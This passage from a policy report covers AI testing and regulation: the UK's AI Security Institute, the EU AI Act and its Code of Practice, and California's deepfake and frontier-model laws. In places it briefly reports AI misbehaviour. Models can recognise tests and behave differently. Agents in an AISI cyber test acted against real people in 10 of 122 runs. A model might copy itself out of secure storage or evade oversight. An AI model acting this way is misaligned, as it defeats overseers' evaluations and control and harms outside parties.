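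AISI acknowledges weaknesses in these estimates. It fits the curve to only a few models, although the February figure stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one of them is left out. METR's results for software tasks imply a similar pace of 4.2 months, which is somewhat reassuring. A more serious problem is that the tests are becoming too easy. Only six tasks take a person eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI set that low limit so that it could compare models over time, but without it the success rates are too high to calculate a horizon.

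Still, repeated testing can make a risk more certain, on Prunkl and Whittlestone's dimensions, before the harm occurs, which neither camp in the 2023 dispute could do by argument. It also partly answers Wu's distrust of forecasts, because officials can update a series of test results every time a new model arrives. The series doesn't show what will happen next, and AISI says its curve is not a prediction.

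### What a test can miss

A test shows only the abilities it was designed to measure, and a failure may mean less than it seems to. The first version of Mythos Preview did not finish Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so nobody learned whether it could handle the industrial equipment. Open-ended tests are better at revealing unexpected abilities. In Zero Energy, the models found ways in that the designers had not planned, and AISI saw them carry out original security research for the first time.

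Test results also go out of date. The version of Mythos Preview that finished Cooling Tower was a later iteration of a model that AISI had already tested, but it had the same name. A law that required one test before each release would not cover this kind of improvement unless it also defined how much a model can change before it needs testing again.

Models can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than bad behaviour. Testing can also do damage. In July 2026, agents in one of the AI Security Institute's own cyber tests acted against real people and organisations on the internet in 10 of 122 runs. The institute disclosed this a week later in its *Incident Report*.

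### The change from "safety" to "security"

The institute grew out of the summit that Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. There, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that covered present and future risks together. It called for attention to fairness, bias and privacy and warned of possible catastrophic harm from the most capable models, with particular concern about biotechnology, cybersecurity and disinformation. The institute's founding paper was similarly broad. It set out plans to test for biased outputs and effects on democracy as well as dangerous abilities and loss of control.

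In February 2025, a new government narrowed the institute's remit. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the institute at the Munich Security Conference and said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. A new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse.

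Kyle (2025) gave several reasons in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee. AI abilities that matter for national security had clearly increased over the previous 18 months, and he thought the public expected an institute like this to deal with them. Other programmes in his department already handled bias, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports solutions to discrimination. He also argued that Britain couldn't benefit economically from AI without reducing its risks.

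Some division of labour makes sense, because people who can build a network for models to attack don't necessarily know much about discrimination in hiring. But supporting new solutions is different from checking each new frontier model for bias, and Kyle didn't name a body that would do those checks.

Ministers also played down the change. Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and his statement in UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) described security as the priority the team had "always focussed on". That may fairly describe how the staff spent their time, but it doesn't match the founding paper.

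Critics raised two objections to the new remit. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* reports that Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which works on the social effects of data and AI, was disappointed by what he saw as a pivot from safety to national security. He connected it with the government's refusal to sign the declaration at that month's AI summit in Paris. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, objected that security itself might get too little scrutiny. In *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, Khlaaf warned that superficial checks could lead to systems being approved for military use before they were ready, and she wanted evaluation kept separate from partnerships with industry.

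Her second point was obviously aimed at the government's agreement with Anthropic, announced on the day of the renaming, to explore using the company's models in public services. One part of the government was seeking to work with a company whose models another part had to test. AISI's published findings don't look lenient, although an alarming score on a cyber evaluation can also serve as an advertisement for the model.

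The new remit covered both near-term and long-term risks. It still included fraud with cloned voices, a clearly near-term risk. It also still included loss of control, and Kyle wrote that the country had to consider risks from "the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. The government removed harms that it did not regard as a matter of security or crime, chiefly discrimination. The change was therefore only partly a victory for long-term concerns over present ones.

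### Elections, discrimination and harms that appear only in use

Some of AISI's work on elections continued under other headings. Its "Human Influence" research category includes RealityTest, a June 2026 test of whether AI systems disclose that they are machines when asked. AISI built the test from the ways real users ask this question, in five languages and in both text and speech. The test is relevant to elections because a fake persona that admits to being a chatbot is much less useful to a propagandist. The persuasion preprint with Oxford came out the same month.

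These studies treat political influence as an ability of a model, which suits an institute that tests models. They don't cover what happens after a fake starts circulating. AISI could measure how convincingly a model argues for a candidate, but it had no part in deciding how quickly Facebook should have removed the Connolly video.

Discrimination is harder to test for in this way. A tester can give a model two identical CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and see whether the scores differ. This test is worth running, but suppose the model passes and an employer then tells it to reject anyone with a career gap of more than a year. If 100 men and 100 women apply, and 10 of the men and 30 of the women have such a gap, 90 men and 70 women go through. The model has treated identical CVs the same way, and the unequal result comes from the employer's instruction and from more of the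 women having taken time off. Neither existed when the tester examined the model.

The American health algorithm described earlier also caused harm through the way people used it. To find this kind of harm, an auditor needs records of actual decisions about people, which have to come from the employer or hospital after the system is in use.

Cyberattacks also depend on their surroundings, since a network with alert defenders is harder to break into than one without. But engineers can add much of what the simulated tests lack, and AISI plans to add active monitoring and real-time incident response to its simulated networks. Nobody can convincingly simulate an employer's applicants, managers and habits, and each employer would need a different simulation. Waiting for evidence from real-world use is also more acceptable for hiring than for a biological weapon, because the harm is easier to put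 right.

There is a good practical reason to test for dangerous abilities before release and audit for discrimination afterwards, but that doesn't mean a government should do only the testing. Fraud, like discrimination, appears mainly when a system is in use, and the government kept it in the institute's remit by setting up a team with the Home Office. The government could have made a similar arrangement with the bodies that enforce equality law.

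### Testing by agreement

AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, whereas the European Union legally requires some evaluations. British ministers have relied on good relations with the companies, and for nearly three years this worked fairly well. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release.

In September 2026, the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. Anthropic had already withheld the latest version of Mythos without giving a reason, according to Business Standard. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that the company had declined to submit a model. AISI regained access after 17 days. On 12 October, the UK government confirmed that AISI was testing the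 latest generation of models, but the episode had shown that a foreign government could interrupt this work with a request.

In November, a Commons committee called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The committee listed ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of any power to access models or any duty to report incidents and near misses. It had heard that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they meet them.

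Under the committee's proposal, ministers would decide which risks society should accept, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and a new regulator could pause risky training or prohibit a release. One advantage of keeping AISI separate from the regulator is that companies may speak more freely to scientists who can't punish them, although the regulator would presumably rely on those scientists' findings.

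The government has been more cautious. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary" in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). In practice, ministers are considering changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which mainly protects essential services. According to IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, the bill would toughen security rules for health, energy and water, bring data centres into scope, and require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Possible additions include near-miss reporting and protection against AI systems that evade human oversight.

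That would put a long-term risk into a law about a present one. It is a sensible way to protect a hospital, which has to keep its systems running whether the attacker is a criminal or an AI agent that nobody controls. But the bill's main duties fall on organisations that might be attacked. A hospital that reports an attack within 24 hours has no say in whether a developer releases its next model, while the committee's regulator would have a say.

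By late November, AISI was sounding more worried. It wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that it believed, though it was highly uncertain, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. It found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham, who had moved AISI to the Cabinet Office after taking office in July, responded with a plan for a G20 agreement in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists independent checks on developers among its principles, and AISI is to publish proposed international standards.

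A British legal power to demand access would help against a reluctant company if it wanted to keep doing business in Britain. But the September interruption began in Washington, and an American company with a legal duty in Britain and a contrary request from the White House would have to defy one of them. An international agreement might solve that problem, which a British law can't.

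## The EU AI Act, one law with separate tiers

The European Union already has some of the legal powers that the Commons committee wants for Britain. Since August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to demand access to a frontier model and order its recall. The powers come from the AI Act, a June 2024 regulation that also covers hiring software, exam marking and fake videos of politicians.

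The Act keeps these subjects apart by regulating models and systems separately. A model is the trained network, and a system is a product built on it, such as a chatbot that screens job applicants. The duties for a system depend mainly on what people use it for, while those for a model depend on how capable it is, regardless of use. Each tier also has its own starting date, set out in the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 113*.

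| Tier | Examples | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | Social scoring, harmful manipulation of individuals | 2 February 2025 |
| General-purpose models | Large language models, with extra duties for the most capable | 2 August 2025, enforceable a year later |
| Transparency | Chatbots, AI-made content, deepfakes | 2 August 2026 |
| Newly banned practices | AI-made intimate images without consent, child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
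| High-risk uses | Hiring, credit scoring, influencing elections | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk products | AI safety components in lifts or medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The Commission's AI Office supervises the models, while national authorities supervise most systems. Anyone who breaks a ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For most other violations the maximum is €15 million or 3%.

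### Rules that depend on use

The bans cover practices that lawmakers considered unacceptable whatever their benefits. For example, nobody may score citizens on their social behaviour and then treat them badly in unrelated contexts, or build a facial recognition database by scraping photographs indiscriminately from the internet.

High-risk uses are legal but carry the heaviest duties. Annex III of the Act lists them in eight areas, including education, employment, policing and border control. The last area includes AI systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote, but excludes tools whose output voters never see, such as software that plans a candidate's travel.

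The provider, meaning the company that puts the system on the market, must manage its risks, check the training data for bias, keep technical records and design the system so that people can oversee it. It must also show that the system meets these requirements. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems such as facial recognition may need an outside body to assess this. The provider of an election tool assesses its own system. It can also conclude that the system poses no significant risk and so falls outside the high-risk tier, but it must document that conclusion and register the system in an EU database.

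Transparency duties apply to chatbots and AI-made content whether or not the use is high-risk. The Act imposes hardly any duties on most other software, such as spam filters.

### Rules that depend on the model

Every provider of a general-purpose model must draw up technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. Systemic risks, as defined in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, are specific to the most capable models, have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely through the products built on them. They can harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

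The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a scientific panel, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*.

A common rule of thumb for estimating training computation is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the network) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, well over the threshold. Llama 3.1 8B trained on the same amount of data but has only 8 billion parameters, which gives about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, a fourteenth of the threshold. This is the small model that Hackenburg and colleagues made much more persuasive with the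 help of a second system.

The threshold may also cover too many models. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety rules for these models assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow them. They cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 FLOP within a few years, most of them no longer at the frontier. They wanted the Commission to raise the threshold, consider tests based on capability, and give companies a quick way to contest the presumption.

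Article 55 sets out four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. RGPD's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* gives the wording of the first three.

- Evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. This includes adversarial testing, the Act's term for red teaming, and a record of the results.
- Assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from developing, selling or using the model.
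- Track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible remedies.
- Protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack.

Article 55 doesn't name biological weapons, cyberattacks or any other specific danger, so a company that read only the Act wouldn't know what to test for.

### The steps in the 2025 Code of Practice

The answer is in a code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025, after nine months of drafting. The part on severe risks, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, names four risks that every signatory must assess:

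- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: the model makes an attack or accident easier to cause, or more damaging.
- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- Cyber offence: the model enables sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation: the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

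None of these has a date attached, unlike Amodei's medium-term risks. The weapons category covers help for experts as well as novices, so a company can't dismiss it by citing the laboratory trial described earlier, which found no benefit for novices.

A signatory goes through roughly the following steps:

1. It writes a safety framework, which includes measurable risk tiers and the safeguards that each tier requires. At least one tier must lie beyond what its current models can do.
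2. It identifies the risks of the particular model and develops scenarios of how each could cause harm.
3. It tests the model, including with open-ended tests that look for unexpected behaviour, and estimates how likely and how severe each harm is. Its testers must draw out at least as much from the model as likely attackers could.
4. It decides whether the risks are acceptable, leaving a safety margin in case the tests underestimated the model or someone gets around the safeguards.
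5. If the risks are not acceptable, it holds back or restricts the model, adds safeguards and goes through the assessment again.
6. It sends the AI Office a report by the time of release, with its test results and its reasons for going ahead.
7. It keeps monitoring the model after release.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises this as a process that repeats until every identified risk is acceptable. As in Britain, the company decides what is acceptable, but in the EU an authority with legal powers receives the reasoning, normally without redactions, and can challenge it.

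Companies must also bring in independent evaluators and give them enough time. The Code suggests at least 20 business days in most cases. If a company searches early and finds nobody qualified, it can go ahead without them, but it must account for the added uncertainty. A company can also skip outside tests if its model is no more dangerous than one that has already been through the process.

For each risk with tiers, the Code also requires companies to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached so far, and to explain their assumptions. These forecasts may become outdated quickly, as AISI's estimates for cyber abilities did. The Code addresses this by requiring companies to review their framework at least once a year and, for their most capable models, to update their reports every six months unless nothing relevant has changed.

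It also partly solves the problem of models that improve without changing their names. If a developer deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines its earlier safety case, the developer must repeat the full assessment before releasing the changed version.

After a serious incident, the deadline for a first report depends on the harm:

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | First report within |
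|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying itself out of secure storage | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The time is counted from when the company learns that its model was involved. The five-day deadline would presumably apply to an event like the Hugging Face break-in. The last row could cover unlawful discrimination, which is not one of the four named risks.

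The Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with Article 55 and show in some other way that it does.

### How new risks get onto the list

Besides the four named risks, a signatory must list other possible dangers to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. The Code's examples include discrimination, damage to mental health, threats to democratic processes and concentration of power. The signatory then checks which of these dangers meet the legal definition of systemic risk, considering past incidents, near misses, and warnings from the AI Office and its scientific panel. It must analyze any that qualify in the same way as the four named risks.

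This allows regulation to cover a new danger without a new law, but it relies on the company to look for risks that would give it more work. The treatment of fundamental rights shows why it matters which list a risk is on. *EU's general purpose AI code*, by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, reports that early drafts of the code included violations of fundamental rights among the core risks. The third draft moved them to the category that companies assess only if they find such a risk. The drafters argued that a developer can't know all the later uses of its model, so the companies that build products on it should take responsibility.

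The result resembles the British decision to stop testing models for bias. It also means that protection against discrimination depends largely on the duties for high-risk uses, and most of those duties don't apply yet.

The remaining way to add a risk is to revise the Code. The lead drafters wanted regular reviews, for example every two years, with emergency updates in very rare cases. They also wanted the AI Office to set up a foresight unit, because its staff were so busy with urgent deadlines that following the frontier of AI was "nobody's job".

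### Harmful manipulation as a legal category

Three of the Act's tiers address persuasion, each with a different legal test. The ban covers subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort a person's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The European Commission's *Recital 29* explains that this includes techniques people notice but can't control or resist. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the threshold as high and partly subjective, although the ban can apply even without intent to manipulate. A chatbot that openly argues for a political party using accurate facts would almost certainly be legal.

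A system counts as high-risk if its provider intends it to influence votes, and a regulator doesn't have to show manipulation. Under the Code, a company can face duties if its model could enable someone to distort beliefs on a large scale, even if nobody has yet tried to use it that way.

A test for this risk has to distinguish harmful manipulation from good arguments, so it can't only measure whether opinions changed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), a Google study, measures how often a model uses manipulative cues and how the model affects people. Its experiments compared participants who talked to a model with participants who used no AI, and varied how explicitly the researchers steered the model. They then measured participants' attitudes and behaviour.

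Counting manipulative cues should help distinguish a model that deceives from one that informs, though someone still has to decide what counts as a cue. Google DeepMind (2026) has added an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety framework and used these tests on Gemini 3 Pro. The Code requires signatories to set measurable tiers for this risk, so other companies need something similar.

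### An election persuasion tool under the Act

Suppose a start-up in Dublin sells a chatbot that messages voters and argues for whichever party has hired it. The chatbot runs on a frontier model that the start-up rents from an American laboratory. Three organisations now have duties:

- The laboratory must test its model for systemic risks and report serious incidents. If it signed the Code, it must specifically assess harmful manipulation. It also has to give the start-up information about what the model can and can't do. These duties have applied since August 2025.
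- The start-up must respect the ban on manipulation and, since August 2026, make sure the chatbot tells voters from the start that it is an AI. It also has to mark the chatbot's text so that software can recognise it as AI-made. From December 2027, it must carry out the risk management, data checks and self-assessment for a high-risk system.
- The party is a "deployer", meaning an organisation that uses an AI system in its work. From December 2027, it must follow the start-up's instructions, appoint competent people to oversee the chatbot and keep its logs.

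France is due to elect a president in April 2027. A party could use the chatbot in that campaign before any of the high-risk duties apply. Voters would know they were talking to a machine, but the *Nature* study suggests that this may not protect them much.

The start-up might avoid the high-risk duties even after December 2027, because they generally don't apply to a type of system already on the market by then unless its design changes significantly. Software rarely stays the same for long, and replacing the underlying model would probably count as a significant change. But the exemption gives companies a reason to launch shortly before the deadline and describe later changes as minor.

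A party could also do without the start-up and instruct an ordinary chatbot to win over voters. The chatbot's maker didn't intend it for elections, so it isn't high-risk when the maker sells it. But the Act treats anyone who gives a system a new, high-risk purpose as its provider, so the party would have to meet the start-up's duties itself. A small local campaign may not realise this.

### A deepfake generator under the Act

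Suppose another company sells an app that makes a realistic video of any well-known person from a typed description. The app isn't high-risk, because its maker intends it for general use. Steptoe notes that the model behind it probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP. That status brings only the basic duties on documentation and copyright. However convincing the videos are, nobody has to run the severe-risk tests unless the model's training took more than 10^25 FLOP or the Commission designates the model.

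The main rule for the app is Article 50, which gives the maker and the user separate duties. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the maker must put a machine-readable mark on every output. A campaign agency that uses the app must add a label that people can see or hear no later than when they first encounter the fake. The agency can't rely on the hidden mark, because a voter shouldn't need special software to learn that a video is fake.

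Makers of systems that came onto the market on or after 2 August 2026 had to mark the systems' output immediately, while makers of older systems had until 2 December 2026. The agency's duty to label deepfakes had no grace period.

To count as a deepfake under the Act, content must resemble something real or plausible and falsely appear authentic. Regulators can consider the expected audience. A European version of the ad with politicians in a Trojan horse might not count, because hardly anyone would believe it. If it did, the agency could disclose the use of AI discreetly, without spoiling the joke, because the Act makes an allowance for evident satire. The Slovak audio clip and the Connolly video would clearly meet the definition.

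However, the labelling duty applies only to people and organisations acting professionally. If a private citizen made the Connolly video for personal reasons and posted it on social media, the Act wouldn't require that person to label it. The maker of the software would still have to mark the video. The mark would help if Facebook looked for it and acted on it, but a platform's duty to deal with election fakes comes from a separate law, the Digital Services Act.

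For sexual deepfakes, the EU went further and made the software company responsible for what its users can produce. Since 2 December 2026, nobody may sell a system intended to make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers general image generators if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. The recitals (explanatory notes) to the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) list possible safeguards such as filtering, refusal training and abuse detection. Lawmakers also expect companies to correct known ways around them.

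A company has to anticipate misuse, build defences and repair them when they fail, much as the Code requires for biological weapons. Here the EU applied the same approach to a harm that is already widespread. It hasn't done so for fake videos of candidates, perhaps because satire and political speech make it much harder to decide which videos a generator should refuse to make.

### The reasons for the delay and the objections to it

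The Digital Omnibus on AI is the set of amendments that also postponed the high-risk duties. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025 as part of a larger package on digital law. Lawmakers split it off and fast-tracked it because the high-risk deadline was close, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It took effect on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026), six days before the duties for the uses in Annex III would have started.

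The duties for hiring or credit software moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The Commission's power to enforce the rules on severe risks from AI models was originally due to begin on the same day as the duties for hiring or credit software, but it now begins 16 months before them.

Lawmakers gave practical reasons. The technical standards that tell companies how to meet the high-risk requirements were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce them. Companies would have had to spend money on compliance without knowing what it required. The model rules had less of this problem because they concern few companies, have a single enforcer and had a code ready by July 2025. So the order doesn't show that the EU considers future catastrophes more important than present discrimination.

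Lawmakers allowed less extra time for the rules on deepfakes. The Commission published its guidelines on Article 50 on 20 July 2026, less than two weeks before the duties began, and the AI Office had finished the related code only six weeks earlier, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *Always read the label*. Even so, lawmakers gave makers of existing generators only four more months to mark their output. Labelling a video is much simpler than proving that hiring software is fair, which probably explains some of the difference.

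Critics see the delay as a retreat. Digital rights groups called the wider package a rollback of protections won over many years. *Governing rapid technological change* describes it as a deregulatory response to geopolitical competition. Its 29 experts, surveyed in 2024, had largely agreed that the future of AI rules in Europe would depend more on implementation and enforcement than on their scope or technical details. On that view, postponing enforcement weakens the law even though its text is unchanged.

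The strongest objection to the delay is that companies gain 16 months to prepare while job applicants go without the Act's checks on software that may reject them. A rejected applicant can still use equality and data protection law, but she may not know that the software was biased, and the Act's documentation could have helped her prove it. The Code had left discrimination mainly to the companies that build products on a model, and the Omnibus then postponed those companies' main duties.

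Lawmakers could have delayed only the duties that needed technical standards. Keeping logs and appointing someone to oversee a hiring tool don't obviously need them. A split like that would have been more complicated for companies to follow, and national authorities would still have had to be ready to enforce it, but it would have protected job applicants sooner.

The model rules may also be weaker in practice than their earlier date suggests. Without enough skilled staff, the AI Office would have trouble judging whether a company has good reasons for releasing a model. The lead drafters of the Code wanted 100 people in the office's safety unit and said the unit could learn from AISI, which pays unusually well for a government body and recruits directly from AI companies. In the Omnibus, lawmakers asked the Commission to give the office enough permanent, technically skilled staff.

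South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, also uses one law with separate tiers. It sets duties for "high-impact" AI in fields such as healthcare, hiring and lending, requires labels on AI-generated content, and makes developers of systems trained with the most compute assess and reduce those systems' risks. The last tier covers systems that reach 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold, and meet other criteria. The act has no list of banned practices, and its maximum fine is only 30 million won, about $20,000. The rules for present harms took effect at the same time as the rest, although the government promised at least a year without fines. Election deepfakes fall mainly under a separate law, which since 2024 has banned them in the 90 days before a vote.

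## California's separate laws for election deepfakes and catastrophic risk

South Korea keeps its ban on election deepfakes separate from its main AI law. California also passed separate laws, on election deepfakes in 2024 and on catastrophic risk from frontier models in 2025. A federal judge has since struck down the two strongest deepfake laws. The frontier-model law is in force, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws.

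### The deepfake laws of 2024

In July 2024, Christopher Kohls, who makes satirical political videos, posted a fake campaign ad in which a clone of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". He labelled it as parody. Elon Musk shared it on X, the platform he owns, where his post drew over 100 million views, according to an October 2024 court order in *Kohls v. Bonta*, the lawsuit that followed. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, replied that manipulating a voice in an ad like this should be illegal. On 17 September he signed three bills:

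- AB 2839 targeted the people who spread fakes. Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California* explains that it banned anyone from knowingly distributing certain deceptive election content with malice in the 120 days before an election and, in some cases, the 60 days after. The content had to look authentic to a reasonable person.
- AB 2655 targeted large online platforms. They had to block deceptive fakes of candidates around elections and label some other content as inauthentic.
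- AB 2355 requires political committees to put a disclaimer on ads that they generate or substantially alter with AI.

Kohls sued within minutes, according to his lawyers' account in Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024). AB 2839 allowed satire only with a disclaimer, and the lawyers said the required text was too large to fit on his videos.

His parody was an awkward basis for a law, because a law written in response to an obvious joke was likely to apply to other jokes too. The MS NOW opinion piece argued that the widely shared fakes of Harris and Trump hadn't convinced anyone they were real.

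### Why a federal court struck down two of the laws

AB 2655 failed because of Section 230, a 1996 federal provision that protects online platforms from liability for most of what their users post. Judge John Mendez ruled from the bench on 5 August 2025 that Section 230 overrode the whole state law, as the Daily Journal's *Federal judge strikes down California deepfake law* (2025) reports. His written judgment, *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025), permanently bars the state from enforcing the law against X and the video site Rumble. He did not rule on the companies' free speech arguments. The judgment protects only those two companies, but its reasoning would apply to any platform.

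A legal duty on platforms would have helped most against an anonymous fake like the Connolly video. If the ruling stands, no American state can impose one in this form, however carefully it drafts the bill. Congress could, because it can amend Section 230.

In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), decided on 29 August, the same court struck down AB 2839 on free speech grounds. An American law that restricts political speech because of its content must pass strict scrutiny, which requires the state to have a compelling interest and to use the least restrictive means of serving it. Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes, and cited the fake Biden robocall as a real example of the danger.

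He objected to the means. AB 2839 banned deceptive content that might harm a candidate but not content that might help one, so it banned a fake of a candidate taking a bribe but not one of the same candidate pulling a child from a fire. Harm only had to be "reasonably likely", and almost anyone who received a fake could sue the person who posted it, even if it hadn't injured them. Mendez also found the law too vague. According to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, he pointed out that the state couldn't say whether Kohls's own video broke it. The compulsory disclaimer didn't save the law either, because a disclaimer on satire would "kill the joke" (Bloomberg Law, *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’*, 2025).

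Mendez listed several narrower laws that might survive. California could punish false speech that actually interferes with voting or intimidates voters, or false statements about the time, place or manner of voting. It could limit lawsuits to candidates whom a fake had harmed. It could also pay for public education about AI.

Under rules like these, the state could still punish the Biden robocall, which told people not to vote. The Slovak audio would be much harder to punish because it contained no false statement about when or where to vote. Šimečka would have needed something like a defamation suit, which no court would have finished in the two days before the election.

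The two sides' experts disagreed about whether fact-checking could work instead. California's expert said that political deepfakes spread too quickly for governments to counter. The plaintiffs' expert pointed to Grok, a chatbot from Musk's AI company, and to Community Notes, a feature that lets X users add corrections to posts. Mendez found that California had no substantial evidence that such methods would fail. That is hard to prove in advance, and fact-checking can be slow to help. People kept watching the Connolly video for hours after Ireland's Electoral Commission had spotted it.

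California appealed in September 2025 and filed its opening brief in January 2026. Its opponents answered in March. AB 2655 was still before the appeal court in July, according to The National Law Review's *Don't California My Arizona* (2026).

The article also describes popular AI videos that supporters of the candidate Spencer Pratt made during that year's Los Angeles mayoral race. They showed him as a Jedi with a lightsaber and as Batman confronting the mayor, Karen Bass. AB 2355 still applied to political committees, but private individuals had made these videos. The ruling had blocked AB 2839, the only one of the three laws that might have applied to them. These videos were harmless, but a private individual could use the same gap to publish a realistic fake.

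### Deepfake laws in other states

Roughly 30 states now have laws on deepfakes in campaign material. Many require a disclaimer instead of banning the content, which is milder than AB 2839, but courts may still reject it. In January 2026, a federal judge blocked a Hawaii law that allowed deceptive election fakes if they carried a disclaimer. She held that compelling a disclaimer also regulates what people say, as The Christian Post's *Court sides with The Babylon Bee, blocks Hawaii anti-deepfake law* reports. If other courts agree, disclaimer laws that apply to private citizens will be hard to defend. Laws that apply only to political committees, like AB 2355, are probably easier to defend, because American courts have long tolerated disclosure rules for campaign spending.

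The National Law Review article recommends Arizona's approach. Arizona requires a disclosure on deceptive deepfakes of candidates in the 90 days before an election, exempts satire and parody, and separately lets candidates sue over digital impersonation. The fine is $10 a day for the first 15 days and $25 a day after that, so someone who left an unlabelled fake online for all 90 days would owe $2,025. That is little money to a campaign that has paid $200,000 to produce an ad. Although the law is easy to defend in court, campaigns may find it easy to ignore.

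### SB 1047 and the veto

Newsom was much more reluctant to regulate severe risks. On 29 September 2024, 12 days after signing the deepfake bills, he vetoed SB 1047. The bill would have made the largest AI developers submit to outside safety audits, build a "kill switch" to shut their models down, and face clearer legal liability for harm, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans after rejecting tougher law* (2026). A California State Assembly analysis says an earlier draft would also have required companies that rent out large computing clusters to know who their customers were and be able to cut off computing power to anyone training an advanced model.

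SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million to train. Newsom objected that it singled out models by size and ignored whether people used them in high-risk settings. Jackson (2025) writes in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms,’ Experts Say* that Newsom complained the bill covered every large model regardless of risk and left out dangerous smaller ones.

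He had a point about size, since Hackenburg and colleagues made a small model as persuasive as one trained with about fifty times as much computation. But a law based only on use also misses some risks, because a model that can help design a virus is dangerous before anyone decides how to use it.

The size objection also can't fully explain the veto, because a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26. The bills differed mainly in what companies had to do once their models crossed it.

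### What SB 53 requires

In his veto message, Newsom asked for rules based on "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities" (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*). He convened a group of experts, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) set out principles that became the basis of SB 53.

Legislators narrowed the bill before it reached the governor. They dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and raised the revenue at which the main duties begin from $100 million to $500 million, according to another California State Assembly analysis. Meta, Alphabet and OpenAI still lobbied against the bill and said they preferred uniform federal rules, while Anthropic supported it, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Newsom signs AI safety law opposed by Meta, Google, OpenAI* (2025). Newsom signed it on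 29 September 2025, a month after Mendez struck down AB 2839.

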